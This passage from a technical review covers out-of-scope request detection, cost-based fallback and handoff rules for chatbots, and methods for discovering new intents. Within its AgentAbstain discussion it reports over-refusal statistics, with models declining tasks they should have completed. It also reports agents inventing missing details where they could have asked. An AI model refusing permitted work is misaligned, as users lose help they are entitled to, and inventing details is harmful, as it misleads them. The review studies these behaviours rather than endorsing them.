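Liu and colleagues also describe several related tests. ToolBeHonest (2024) gives models a fixed list of tools without letting them try the tools. Leading models scored between 37% and 45% at recognizing tasks that the tools couldn't solve. Noisy-ToolBench includes requests that the tools can't carry out and others with missing details, and agents tested on it made up the missing details instead of asking for them. Luo, Wen and Wang (2026) altered existing tests so that, for example, the item an agent has to buy doesn't exist, and measured how quickly the agent stopped. These tests measure different things, so their scores don't show whether agents have improved.

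Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, studied tasks that need no tool, such as simple arithmetic. The models could have answered directly, but they seemed to use tools just because they were available. On 750 easy tasks, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B made 864.

Instructions to use tools sparingly also discouraged necessary calls. At the rates Sun and colleagues measured for Qwen3 4B, making one fewer call per task on average would lower accuracy by about 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Yet a simple classifier could predict whether a task needed a tool from the models' internal activity before they answered, with an AUROC between 89% and 96%. The models therefore had information that their behavior didn't reflect. The experiment didn't test whether they have similar information about tasks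 that no tool fits.

### When the intent is right but the goal is incomplete

An assistant can also match a request to the correct intent and still misunderstand what the user wants. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, give the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but the chatbot pays immediately from the checking account, which triggers overdraft fees. Paying a bill is a supported service, so even a perfect out-of-scope detector would accept the request.

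Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models could work out such unstated goals. They created 500 planning puzzles in which a person has up to six goals but states only some of them. The model receives the stated goals, the plan the person expects, and descriptions of the real situation and of what the person believes about it. It then has to list all the person's goals and no others.

The best model in the main comparison, Qwen3.5 27B, got the complete list of goals right in 52% of puzzles about planetary rovers but only 12% of those about satellites. Gemma 4 26B's scores ranged from 4% to 31% across the five types of puzzle. Mistral Small 24B added goals that the person didn't have in 82% of its answers to puzzles about stacking blocks. None of the models asked a question first, but the prompt had told them to name the goals and hadn't suggested asking. The puzzles are artificial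 and the models are fairly small, so the scores don't predict how often a bank's assistant would misread a payment request, but they do suggest that identifying a goal takes more than choosing the right service.

### When the nearest goal is a useful guess

Some false acceptances help the user. The chatbots in HINT3 that mistook a question about delivery during a lockdown for a postal-code check may still have answered part of it. In the robot experiments, people who wanted the cup kept away from their bodies sometimes got this from a robot that was avoiding the laptop. This works only while the two goals require the same movement. If someone moved the laptop, the robot might carry the cup close to the person's body.

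AgentAbstain's rules also allow useful substitutes. If the tool for forwarding an email is broken, an agent should copy the message into a new one, since the result is the same. It also should not refuse just because a user wants to depart from the usual policy.

Rejecting too much also leaves users without help. When out-of-scope requests are rare, a detector may reject more supported requests than unsupported ones, as in the earlier example with a 2% share. If the robot had discarded everything that fitted poorly, it would have ignored some people's demonstrations about the table. In AgentAbstain, Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at declining, with 79.0% correct, but it handled only 76.5% of the tasks it should have completed. Gemini 3 Flash scored 43.6% on declining and 91.7% on completing tasks. Some of Opus's failures to complete tasks may have been ordinary mistakes rather than refusals,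 but across models and categories, higher scores on declining tended to go with slightly lower scores on completing tasks, and vice versa.

Whether a guess is acceptable depends largely on whether the user can notice and undo a mistake. A customer who wanted an exchange rate but is shown a balance loses a few seconds and can ask again. If the assistant sends money to the wrong account, the customer may not notice for days and may never get it back. Since the models in AgentAbstain were no more cautious about actions than about reports, developers can't rely on a model to make this distinction. They can instead design the system to display information based on a guess but require stronger evidence before it moves money.

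## Fallback replies, clarifying questions and handoff to a person

A detector estimates how likely a request is to be out of scope, but the system still has to choose a response. The best choice depends on how serious each mistake would be.

### Chow's rule

Chow proposed the standard rule for this choice in 1970. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, a classifier should abstain when the expected cost of a prediction is higher than the cost of abstaining. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, assigns a cost *C<sub>c</sub>* to a correct prediction, *C<sub>e</sub>* to a wrong one and *C<sub>r</sub>* to a rejection, with *C<sub>r</sub>* between the other two. If a correct prediction costs nothing, the system rejects a request when

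$$\max_k p_k \le 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

Suppose a wrong action by the bank assistant has a loss of 20 and a handoff to a human agent has a loss of 5. The assistant should act only if its confidence is above 75%. If a handoff had a greater loss than a wrong action, the assistant should never hand off. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the loss from rejection can vary by input. An assistant could use this to hand off less readily at night, when fewer agents are working.

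### Acting, asking or handing off

An assistant can also ask a clarifying question. Let *p* be the probability that a request is out of scope. Acting costs 20 if the request is out of scope and nothing otherwise. A handoff always costs 5. A question costs 1 for the customer's time, plus 5 more if the request is out of scope, because the assistant then has to hand it off.

| Response | Expected cost | If *p* is 2% | If *p* is 30% | If *p* is 90% |
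|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 20*p* | 0.4 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Ask | 1 + 5*p* | 1.1 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Hand off | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Acting has a lower expected loss than asking when 20*p* is less than 1 + 5*p*, or when *p* is below 1/15 (6.7%). Asking has a lower expected loss than a handoff when 1 + 5*p* is less than 5, or when *p* is below 80%. The assistant should therefore act below 6.7%, ask between 6.7% and 80%, and hand off above 80%. If it could not ask, it would switch from acting to handing off at 25%, which is equivalent to Chow's 75% confidence threshold.

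If the action is a transfer that the bank can't reverse, and a mistake costs 200, the assistant should act only if *p* is below 1/195, or about 0.5%. The upper limit stays at 80%, because neither a question nor a handoff risks a wrong transfer as long as the customer's answer reveals the problem. If the mistake only shows an unwanted balance on the screen and costs 2, acting always has the lowest expected cost. With these figures, a question can be the best choice only if a wrong action costs more than 6.25.

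A single threshold for all intents therefore makes little sense when some actions are much riskier than others. Separate thresholds can also help when the estimated probabilities contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is then no longer optimal, and that a threshold for each class can give a better trade-off. Its tests used remote-sensing images.

Out-of-scope requests cause a more basic difficulty because, as Dalitz points out in *kNN Confidence and Rejection*, Chow assumed that all the classes and their probabilities were known in advance. The classifier gave the request to send 500 euros to Lisbon a 98.7% probability of being an ordinary transfer. If the assistant took the remaining 1.3% as *p*, it would act when a mistake costs 20 and ask when a mistake costs 200. At the higher cost, it would also ask about every domestic transfer with the same score.

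Developers should instead get *p* from a detector whose scores they have checked against labeled in-scope and out-of-scope requests. The value of *p* also depends on how common out-of-scope requests are. If their share is 2%, the evidence from a message must favor "out of scope" by a factor of 3.5 before *p* reaches 6.7% and a question is worthwhile. With Curekart's share of 54%, the evidence must favor "in scope" by a factor of 16 before the assistant should act without asking.

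### What the platforms do

Commercial platforms usually give developers a threshold and a standard reply instead of a cost calculation. Google Cloud's *Default intents* describes the fallback intent in Dialogflow ES, which comes with replies such as "I didn't get that. Can you say it again?" Developers can change the wording, but Google advises them to still tell users that the system did not recognize their input. This is good advice for a garbled message, but a customer who has clearly asked for an unsupported service will gain nothing by repeating the request.

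Developers can also give the fallback intent negative examples. A room-booking service might add "I'd like to buy a book about rooms", so that this request doesn't match the intent for booking a room.

Amazon Lex, the chatbot platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS), also has a fallback intent. Developers can't add example utterances to it, but they can attach a program that runs whenever it matches. Rustagi, a software manager at Amazon, gives the example of a user who asks how much the company spent last quarter. No other intent matches, so the program opens a ticket for a human operator and the chatbot asks for an email address. The user gets an answer later without waiting in a queue.

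According to AWS's *Improve intent classification and slot resolution in Lex V2 with assisted NLU*, Lex can also be set to call a language model when the ordinary classifier's confidence is too low or when the message would otherwise go to the fallback intent. Another feature, off by default, asks the user to choose among the intents the model rates most likely. AWS's *Resolve ambiguous user inputs with Intent Disambiguation* says that the list can have two to five intents and has three by default. Developers can set the length of the list, the message above it and the displayed names, but there is no setting for a "none of these" choice.

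### A two-stage fallback, turn by turn

Rasa's *Fallback and Human Handoff* describes a longer procedure. Its example configuration triggers a fallback when every intent has a confidence below 0.7. If confidence were an accurate probability, 0.7 would be the right threshold between acting and asking when the penalty for a wrong action in the earlier calculation is about 8.3, but it would be far too lenient for a transfer.

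Suppose a bank uses this procedure, and a customer types "can my sister in lisbon have 500 from me by friday". The classifier's best guess is "transfer money", with a confidence of 0.55, so the assistant asks whether she wants to transfer money. She does, and says yes. Rasa then continues as if the classifier had been confident from the start, and the assistant asks for an account number that it will later reject.

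She might instead think the question is about her own accounts and say no. The assistant then asks her to rephrase, and she writes "send money to an account in Portugal". If this scores 0.8 for "transfer money", the assistant accepts it without another question. If it scores below 0.7, the assistant asks her to confirm its new guess. It reaches the final step only if she says no again. By default, that step is a short apology that it can't help.

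By then she has sent four messages, and she still doesn't know whether the bank lacks the service or the assistant misunderstood her. Rasa also resets the conversation to the point before the fallback began, because the failed turns could distort the assistant's later predictions. If she tries again, she may therefore get the same questions.

Rasa's guide offers a better way to handle unsupported requests that developers can anticipate. They can create a separate intent for each one and write a reply that shows the system understood it. In the guide's example, the assistant tells a user who wants to apply for a job that it can't help with job applications yet. The bank could do the same for foreign transfers and tell customers where they can make them.

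Rasa has since put the open-source product with this two-stage procedure into maintenance mode. In its current platform, the assistant offers the user up to three tasks to choose from by default, and there is no limit on how many times it asks for clarification. Developers who want a limit must count the questions and trigger a handoff themselves. The default handoff only tells the user that the assistant can't help, so developers must also write the code that connects the user to a person.

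Microsoft recommends asking no more than two fallback questions before directing the customer to a person or another resource. It also suggests writing at least three versions of each fallback so that customers don't read the same sentence twice. Microsoft's *Customize the bot behavior when no intent is triggered* describes a chatbot that automatically hands the customer off to a live agent after two failed prompts.

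### Questions that lead back to the wrong list

The wording of a reply affects supported and unsupported requests differently. The table compares three replies to the balance request "am i broke yet" and to the request for a transfer to Lisbon.

| Reply | "Am i broke yet" | Transfer to Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you want to check your balance, transfer money or report a lost card?" | The customer chooses the balance and gets it | The customer may choose "transfer money" and start the wrong procedure |
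| "What would you like to do?" | A plainer wording will probably match | A plainer wording may match "transfer money" even more strongly |
| "I can't send money abroad." | The reply makes no sense | The customer knows at once to look elsewhere |

A list of supported intents works well if it includes what the customer wants. Otherwise, it encourages the customer to choose the closest option, and the system then treats that choice as confirmation. A "none of these" option helps only if the customer can tell that, for example, a bank's "transfer money" option excludes foreign transfers. The bank could avoid the problem by naming the option "transfer money within this country".

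The cost calculation assumed that a question always reveals an out-of-scope request. If 30% of customers with such a request instead choose a supported intent from the list, and the assistant acts on it, the expected cost of asking rises from 1 + 5*p* to 1 + 9.5*p* when a wrong action costs 20. The assistant should then act when *p* is below 9.5% and hand off when it is above 42%, rather than 80%. If a wrong action costs 200, it should hand off above 6.3%. A question is therefore a weak safeguard for an irreversible action unless it mentions the relevant limit, for example by asking whether the sister's account is in the same country.

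An open question doesn't suggest a wrong answer, and the customer's next message may contain the missing detail. But the question doesn't show the customer what the assistant can do. And if the classifier has no feature for the destination country, a clearer request for a foreign transfer will only look more like a request for a domestic one.

The most useful reply to an unsupported request is a plain statement of what the system can't do, but to give it, the system must identify what the customer asked for. A detector that only measures distance from the supported intents can't do this. Developers need separate intents for common unsupported requests, as in Rasa's guide, or a language model with a written description of the scope. If the system rejects a supported request by mistake, this statement is the worst reply, because the customer will believe that the service doesn't exist.

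### What users prefer after a breakdown

*Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compares eight ways for a chatbot to respond when its confidence in every intent is too low. In its banking scenario, a customer wants to add a daughter to a credit card account, and the chatbot's best guess is that the customer wants to add a credit card. The chatbot could act on that guess, repeat its opening prompt, ask the customer to confirm the guess, offer a list of likely intents, or transfer the customer to a person. The other three responses explain the problem. Two show which words led to the guess, and one of these also asks the customer to confirm it, while the third points out the words the chatbot didn't understand.

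The researchers wrote 48 conversations, one for each combination of the eight responses, three settings (banking, shopping and travel) and two outcomes (the customer's second attempt succeeded or failed). Participants recruited online read two conversations with the same setting and outcome, chose the chatbot they preferred and explained why. Of 340 completed tasks, the researchers discarded 137 because the participants failed attention checks, which left 203 people and 1,624 comparisons.

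They ranked the responses with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response *i* a strength *a<sub>i</sub>* and estimates the probability that people prefer it to response *j*:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{a_i}}{e^{a_i} + e^{a_j}}$$

The list of likely intents ranked first, significantly ahead of each of the other seven responses. Participants said it was faster, needed less typing and made the chatbot seem more intelligent, although some found it cluttered or unnatural. Pointing out the unfamiliar words ranked second. Acting on the best guess without comment ranked poorly, and some participants called it rude, but the differences among the lowest-ranked responses were too small to be reliable.

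Handoff ranked last when the second attempt succeeded and second when that attempt failed, even though the human agent in the scenario couldn't solve the problem immediately. The odds that a participant preferred handoff were about four times as high after a failed second attempt as after a successful one. The setting made no significant difference.

These results need caution when applied to out-of-scope requests. In the successful conversations, the chatbot could do what the customer wanted once it understood the request, so the list of intents was useful. The failed conversations are closer to the out-of-scope case, because no rephrasing can make an unsupported request succeed. Participants still liked the list in those conversations, partly because it included "none of the above". One participant liked it because it "ends the conversation quicker when it doesn't understand". Ashktorab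 and colleagues caution that a list may not contain the right suggestion in real use. Their participants also only read about a wrong choice and did not experience its consequences.

Later work suggests that no single repair suits every situation. In *Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns* (2023), participants' written answers hinted that the best repair may depend on the kind of request. The University of Passau's *New Publication in MISQ on the Design of Chatbot Interactions* describes a field experiment by Gnewuch and Reinkemeier, in which a major insurer's customer service chatbot worked with customers to resolve misunderstandings. The experiment suggests that this approach can resolve more breakdowns. This is stronger evidence than a stated preference because the customers were making real requests, not taking part in prepared conversations.

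*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared users' preferences among rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from language-model assistants. The wording of an apology matters less when the customer still can't complete the task. The 2019 study made the same objection to earlier research on polite robots, and compared responses that might help people complete their tasks.

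### Handing over the conversation

Rasa's *Handling deviations from the happy path* lists two triggers for a handoff: the user asks for a person, or the assistant can't handle the request. The cost calculation adds a third trigger, a high probability that the request is out of scope, in which case the assistant can skip the clarifying questions.

The human agent needs to know what has already happened. In Rasa's example, the channel stops sending messages to the chatbot and passes the transcript so far to the human agent. The program passes on the transcript before erasing the failed turns from the chatbot's own record, so the agent can see the requests that the chatbot rejected. Without the transcript, the customer has to explain everything again, and the failed questions do more harm than was assumed in the calculation.

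Waiting also raises the penalty for a handoff. Suppose a long queue increases it from 5 to 12. If the assistant asks a clarifying question about an out-of-scope request, it still has to hand the request off, so the expected penalty for asking rises to 1 + 12*p*, where *p* is the probability that the request is out of scope. If a wrong action has a penalty of 20, the assistant should now act when *p* is below 12.5% instead of 6.7%, and hand off directly only when *p* is above 92%. By this calculation, if a bank cuts its support staff, it is reasonable for its assistant to take more risks with customers' requests.

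In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reviewed how banks use chatbots, drawing partly on complaints. Its report, *Chatbots in consumer finance*, estimates that 37% of the US population used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It describes "doom loops", in which a chatbot keeps giving unhelpful replies and offers no way to reach a person. According to the report, these loops often start when a problem is outside what the chatbot can handle.

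One person received a debt collection notice from a company where they had no account, and the company's chatbot kept telling them to log in. Another tried to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due, but the chatbot "kept sending me in circles", and the customer expected a late fee. A third person complained of spending two weeks trying to reach a representative about a credit report that was holding up a mortgage refinancing. In a survey cited in the report, 78% of people who had used a chatbot needed a person after it failed to help them.

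The complaints show how customers get trapped, but not how often, because people with no problem have no reason to complain. The survey figure may also come from an unrepresentative sample.

The report suggests that companies may accept such failures because chatbots save them money, citing an estimate of about $0.70 per customer interaction compared with human agents, while the customer pays the late fee. If a wrong action costs the bank only 5 and the customer bears the other 15, a bank that counts only its own costs will always find it cheapest to act, so it will never ask a question or hand off to a person. The containment rate rewards the same behavior.

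Existing law limits this in some cases. The CFPB notes that chatbots must comply with federal consumer financial law and that companies must recognize when a customer is disputing a charge. A chatbot that reacts only to certain words may miss the dispute, so a detection error could also be a legal violation. In the European Union, Directive 2023/2673 gives consumers of financial services sold at a distance the right to ask for a person when the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. They can ask before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterward.

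When a customer types a request for a person, the classifier still has to recognize it, and it can fail to do so, as in the earlier example of a user who wants an agent to discuss a retirement account. A permanent button that connects the customer to a person bypasses the classifier.

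## Grouping rejected requests into new intents

Rejected messages show what customers wanted and didn't get. If 40 people a month ask the bank assistant to send money abroad, the bank may decide to offer that service, but first someone has to notice that 40 differently worded messages contain the same request. New intent discovery groups unlabeled utterances so that each group corresponds to an intent the system doesn't yet support.

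### Three versions of the task

In the unsupervised version of this task, a program has only unlabeled utterances. In the semi-supervised version, it also has labeled examples of some known intents, and the unlabeled utterances include both known and new intents. A typical test treats 75% of a dataset's intents as known and provides labels for 10% of the examples of those intents.

Either way, the result is a set of groups, and the assistant's classifier still recognizes only its old intents. *Generalized Intent Discovery* (Mou, He and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces a further task of the same name. The goal is to train a single classifier for all *N* + *M* intents, using labeled examples of the *N* known intents and unlabeled requests for the *M* new ones.

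### Scoring a grouping

To test a method, researchers take a labeled dataset, hide the labels, cluster the requests, and compare the clusters with the real intents. The clusters have no names, so to compute clustering accuracy, researchers first pair each cluster with at most one intent, choosing the pairs that make the most requests correct. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possible pairing.

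Suppose a program sorts 100 rejected requests to the bank assistant into three clusters.

| Real intent | Cluster A | Cluster B | Cluster C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send money abroad | 34 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| Open a joint account | 3 | 25 | 2 | 30 |
| Dispute a charge | 5 | 3 | 22 | 30 |

The best pairing matches A with foreign transfers, B with joint accounts and C with disputes. That makes 34 + 25 + 22 = 81 requests correct, so accuracy is 81%.

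Normalized mutual information (NMI) needs no pairing. It measures how much a request's cluster *C* reduces uncertainty about its intent *Y*:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(C;Y)}{H(C)+H(Y)}$$

Here *I* is the mutual information between clusters and intents, and *H* is entropy. NMI is 0 if the clusters carry no information about the intents and 1 if the two match perfectly. For this table it is 0.44.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of requests:

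$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S-E}{P-E}$$

*S* is the number of pairs that share both a cluster and an intent, here 1,116. *E* is the number expected from random shuffling of the requests among clusters of the same sizes, here 561. *P* is the average of the number of pairs that share a cluster and the number that share an intent, here 1,666. The ARI is therefore 0.50, where 0 is the score expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

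Now suppose the program divides cluster A in two. Of the 34 foreign-transfer requests, the 18 from people who want to send money go into one part, and the 16 from people asking what a transfer costs go into the other. The eight stray requests are divided between the two parts.

| | Three clusters | Four clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 65% |
| NMI | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| ARI | 0.50 | 0.39 |

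Only one half of the old cluster can pair with "send money abroad", so all 16 requests about cost now count as errors. But the bank might prefer this grouping, because it can answer questions about cost with just a list of fees. *TraceCompiler* (2026) reports a real case in which a program sorted customer dialogues into 50 clusters, although the reference labels covered only nine subjects. Of the dialogues it clustered, 93% had their cluster's most common label, but the ARI was only 0.235. According to the paper, rerunning the released program on the released data does not reproduce these figures.

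### DeepAligned, step by step

Most methods turn the utterances into embeddings and group them with k-means. This algorithm starts with *K* centers, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Ordinary embeddings give poor groups because they reflect wording and subject as well as the user's goal. *Discovering New Intents with Deep Aligned Clustering* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduces DeepAligned, which alternates between grouping the utterances and improving the embeddings.

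DeepAligned first trains BERT to classify the few labeled examples of known intents. It then discards the final classification layer and keeps the encoder, which has learned something about how intents differ. Next, it embeds all the training utterances, runs k-means, and uses each utterance's cluster number as a temporary label, or pseudo-label. It trains the encoder and a new classifier to predict these pseudo-labels, then clusters the updated embeddings.

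Requests about foreign transfers may be cluster 3 in one round and cluster 7 in the next, even if the group has hardly changed. A classifier that had learned to predict "3" would then have to unlearn it. DeepCluster, an older method for images, avoided this by resetting the classifier every round, which also discarded what it had learned. DeepAligned instead matches each new cluster center with an old one, again using the Hungarian algorithm, and gives the new cluster the old number. After the last round, a final run of k-means produces the groups.

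With three quarters of the intents known, DeepAligned's accuracy was 86.5% on CLINC150 and 64.9% on BANKING77. When Zhang and colleagues reset the classifier each round instead of matching clusters, accuracy fell to 55.8% and 41.3%. When they kept the matching but skipped the training on labeled examples, it fell to 28.6% and 15.4%. These scores cover both known and new intents. Because 113 of the 150 intents in CLINC150 were known, a high score there is weaker evidence of accuracy on new intents than it seems.

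### Neighbors instead of pseudo-labels

DeepAligned uses k-means clusters as pseudo-labels, so if k-means puts an utterance in the wrong cluster, DeepAligned trains on the mistake. *New Intent Discovery with Pre-training and Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces MTP-CLNN, a two-stage method that replaces the pseudo-labels with the weaker assumption that utterances with similar embeddings usually share an intent.

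In the first stage, BERT learns to classify labeled requests from another dataset, covering 120 of CLINC150's intents. It also learns to fill in missing words in the unlabeled utterances, which familiarizes it with the vocabulary of the new domain. In the second stage, the method finds each utterance's nearest neighbors, 50 of them for BANKING77, and uses contrastive training to pull neighbors together. The loss for utterance *i* is

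$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{j\in C_i}\log\frac{e^{\,h_i\cdot h_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\,h_i\cdot h_k/\tau}}$$

where *h* is an embedding, *C<sub>i</sub>* contains the utterances in the batch that count as similar to *i*, and *τ* controls how sharply the loss distinguishes close embeddings from distant ones. Standard contrastive training counts only altered copies of the same utterance as similar, so it can push apart two requests for the same service. Including neighbors in *C<sub>i</sub>* reduces this problem. K-means then produces the final groups.

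The table gives accuracy on BANKING77, with labels for 10% of the examples of each known intent.

| Known intents | DeepAligned | MTP-CLNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.9% |
| 25% | 49.7% | 71.4% |
| 50% | 59.3% | 75.2% |
| 75% | 65.9% | 79.7% |

With no labeled banking requests, MTP-CLNN did as well as DeepAligned did with three quarters of the intents known. Most of the improvement came from the first stage. With no known intents, k-means on unmodified BERT embeddings scored 16.3%, the first stage raised this to 58.0%, and the second added eight points. However, the method is not fully unsupervised, because the encoder had learned from thousands of labeled requests in other domains. It also uses the number of intents to choose how many neighbors to consider, and a developer grouping rejected requests doesn't know that number.

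### How many intents are there?

K-means always returns as many clusters as it is asked for. DeepAligned estimates the right number by starting with one that is too large, *K*′, and counting only the clusters of at least average size. If there are *n* utterances and cluster *i* contains |*S<sub>i</sub>*| of them, the estimate is

$$K = \sum_{i=1}^{K'} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|S_i| \ge n/K'\,\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For CLINC150, with 18,000 training queries and *K*′ = 300, a cluster needs at least 60 queries to count. With three quarters of the intents known, the estimate was 129 intents instead of 150, and on BANKING77 it was 67 instead of 77.

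Zhang and colleagues obtained these errors of 13% to 14% with *K*′ set to exactly twice the true number of intents. Across both datasets and three proportions of known intents, 41% to 44% of the initial clusters passed the size test. If about the same share passes at other values of *K*′, the estimate depends mostly on the developer's first guess. A later test in *Large Language Models Meet Open-World Intent Discovery and Recognition* (Song, He and colleagues, 2023) supports this suspicion. For sets of 5, 10 and 15 intents, DeepAligned's rule gave estimates of 4, 11 and 11 when *K*′ was twice the true number, and 8, 16 and 16 when it was three times the true number.

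*Discovering New Intents Using Latent Variables* (2022) describes a method that keeps revising its estimate of the number of intents during clustering. The method estimated 130 intents for CLINC150 and 73 for BANKING77, but it started from twice the true number.

Underestimating the number of intents forces different intents to share a cluster. DeepAligned's accuracy on CLINC150 fell from 86.5% with the true number to 77.2% with its own estimate, 129. Mou and colleagues tested 60 new intents from the same dataset, and an estimate of 47 reduced their best method's accuracy on new intents from 91.9% to 74.9%. Most of that loss was unavoidable with 47 clusters, which can be matched to only 47 intents. Because the test requests were spread evenly over the 60 intents, accuracy could not exceed 78.3%.

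An estimate that is too high splits intents, as in the example of foreign transfers. This is probably better than an estimate that is too low if a developer reads the clusters before using them, because merging two clusters that clearly belong together takes a moment, whereas separating two mixed intents means reading every message.

### One classifier for old and new intents

The simplest way to extend a classifier is to cluster the new requests, treat the cluster numbers as labels, and retrain on old and new examples together. Any clustering mistakes then become wrong labels in the training data. Mou and colleagues compared this pipeline with an end-to-end method that learns the clusters and the classifier at the same time.

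The end-to-end method runs each unlabeled request through the encoder twice, with dropout on, so that the two embeddings differ slightly. It trains the classifier to predict, from each embedding, the cluster that the classifier assigned to the other. All these predictions would be correct if every request were in the same cluster, so the method also spreads each training batch evenly over the *M* clusters.

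On BANKING77, with 46 known and 31 new intents, the end-to-end method classified 92.8% of requests for known intents correctly and 72.3% of those for new ones. The pipeline with DeepAligned scored 91.7% and 69.1%. On CLINC150, with 90 known and 60 new intents, the end-to-end method scored 98.3% and 91.9%. The lower scores on BANKING77 fit the pattern in detection, where intents within a single subject are harder to tell apart.

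Combining old and new data can also make an existing system less accurate on the intents it already handles. When DeepAligned clustered requests for known and new intents together, its accuracy on BANKING77's known intents was only 82.3%.

### Asking a language model to sort the messages

A language model can propose groups for a list of messages without any training on them. Song and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT in 2023. They gave it five BANKING77 questions per new intent and stated the number of groups in the prompt. DeepAligned also had labeled examples of 15 known intents.

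| New intents | BERT without fine-tuning | ChatGPT | DeepAligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 88% | 100% |
| 10 | 36% | 78% | 79% |
| 15 | 29% | 58% | 75% |

Even with only 75 questions from 15 intents, ChatGPT left about 24% of the questions out of its groups and put another 4% in more than one. When the prompt didn't state the number of groups, ChatGPT made 23 instead of 15. Giving it examples of the known intents lowered its accuracy from 58% to 50%, although the fine-tuned methods benefit from such examples.

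ChatGPT could also name its groups, which k-means cannot do, but the names varied in breadth between runs. For questions about topping up an account with Apple Pay or Google Pay, the name referred to mobile payment services in one run and to various ways of adding money in another. In a third, it was just "Payment related inquiries".

### Smaller jobs for the language model

Later methods give the language model a few utterances at a time and leave the overall grouping to an ordinary clustering algorithm. In *SPILL* (Lin, Hasibi and Verberne, 2025), an encoder finds 20 candidates for each utterance, and the language model picks those with the same intent. SPILL then replaces the utterance's embedding with the average of that embedding and those of the chosen candidates.

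Averaging works because differences in wording partly cancel out. If embeddings vary around the center of their intent with variance *σ*², the average of one utterance and *k* others drawn at random from the same intent has variance *σ*²/(*k* + 1). Adding three utterances from the same intent would therefore cut the variance to a quarter. SPILL's candidates are mostly close neighbors instead of random draws, so the real reduction may be smaller. Adding an utterance from a different intent pulls the embedding toward that intent.

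The same team's next method, *LUMI* (Lin, Hasibi and Verberne, 2025), has a language model write a short label for each utterance and then pick any others that fit from the labels of similar utterances. LUMI averages the embeddings of the labels and combines the result with the utterance's own embedding. It then averages these combined embeddings across utterances, giving more weight to those that share more labels. If one message has the labels "foreign transfer", "send money" and "exchange rate" and another has "foreign transfer", "send money" and "fees", they share two of four distinct labels, so the weight is 0.5.

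The table compares the two methods when both use the same encoder (Instructor) and language model (Gemma 2 9B). MTOP and MASSIVE are collections of requests to voice assistants in which some intents are much more common than others.

| Dataset | Encoder alone | SPILL | LUMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 65.5% | 71.1% | 65.7% |
| CLINC150 | 81.7% | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| MTOP | 33.5% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
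| MASSIVE | 55.9% | 62.4% | 65.3% |

LUMI's labels were too broad for BANKING77. The model wrote "card top up issue" for two questions that the dataset assigns to different intents, "automatic top up" and "pending top up". On average, each label covered 1.70 real intents in BANKING77 but only 1.19 in CLINC150. Neither method needs the number of intents to improve the embeddings, but k-means used the true number for the final grouping in both tests.

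### Summaries and rewritten messages

Wang, Yang and Lin (2025), in *NILC*, use the language model to summarize clusters and clarify ambiguous messages. The model reads about ten messages from each cluster and writes a single question to represent them. NILC then assigns each utterance *x* to the cluster *k* with the lowest cost:

$$f_k(x) = \lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2 + \alpha\,[1-\cos(x,\theta_k)] + \beta\cos(x,\theta_{k'})$$

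Here *μ<sub>k</sub>* is the average embedding of the cluster, *θ<sub>k</sub>* is the embedding of its summary, and *θ<sub>k′</sub>* is the summary embedding most similar to *θ<sub>k</sub>*. The last term penalizes an assignment if the utterance also fits the cluster with the most similar summary.

NILC then selects the utterances whose assignment is most uncertain and has the model rewrite them. For example, the programming question title "Confusion regarding laziness" becomes a question about laziness in functional programming languages such as Haskell, which makes the right cluster much easier to find. NILC keeps a rewrite only if it lowers the clustering objective, but a rewrite can fit a cluster better without preserving what the user meant. For a terse message such as "card abroad", the model could invent a problem that the customer never had.

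With GPT-4o mini and no labeled examples, NILC scored 59.5% on BANKING77 and 68.8% on M-CID, a small set of questions about COVID-19. USNID, whose encoder NILC uses, scored 55.1% and 57.4%. With labels for some intents, NILC reached 81.1% and 85.1%, compared with USNID's 78.5% and 78.8%. The source of the 11-point gain on M-CID without labels is unclear, since removing either the summaries or the rewriting lowered the score by less than 1.5 points.

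Without labels from the target domain, MTP-CLNN's published scores of 65.9% and 79.1% are higher than NILC's. The two papers may not have used the same test questions, but the difference suggests that labeled requests from other domains can help more than a language model.

### Results from 2026

In *LEDGER* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), a language model judges whether two texts belong together by giving a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. If each text is a candidate for the other, the pair gets two scores, which LEDGER treats as stronger evidence than one. High-scoring pairs are linked in a network. If A links to B and B links to C, a second model can learn that A and C are related, even if the language model never compared them. Across seven datasets and four encoders, LEDGER had the highest average accuracy and NMI of the six methods compared.

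*RAILS*, from the customer-support company Zendesk, keeps a growing list of labels instead of using k-means. It sends the language model 15 tickets at a time, along with the existing labels most similar to each one. For each ticket, the model reuses a label, writes a new one, or marks the ticket as noise. If a new label's embedding is very close to an existing label's, RAILS merges the two.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, RAILS averaged 59.3% accuracy on six datasets, compared with 51.2% for the best earlier method it was compared with. On MTOP it scored 76.2% and LUMI 54.0%, but on MASSIVE's intents it scored 60.4% and LUMI 65.3%. RAILS didn't need the number of intents in advance, but its prompt for each dataset included examples of how specific the labels should be, which gave the model a hint from someone who knew the right answers.

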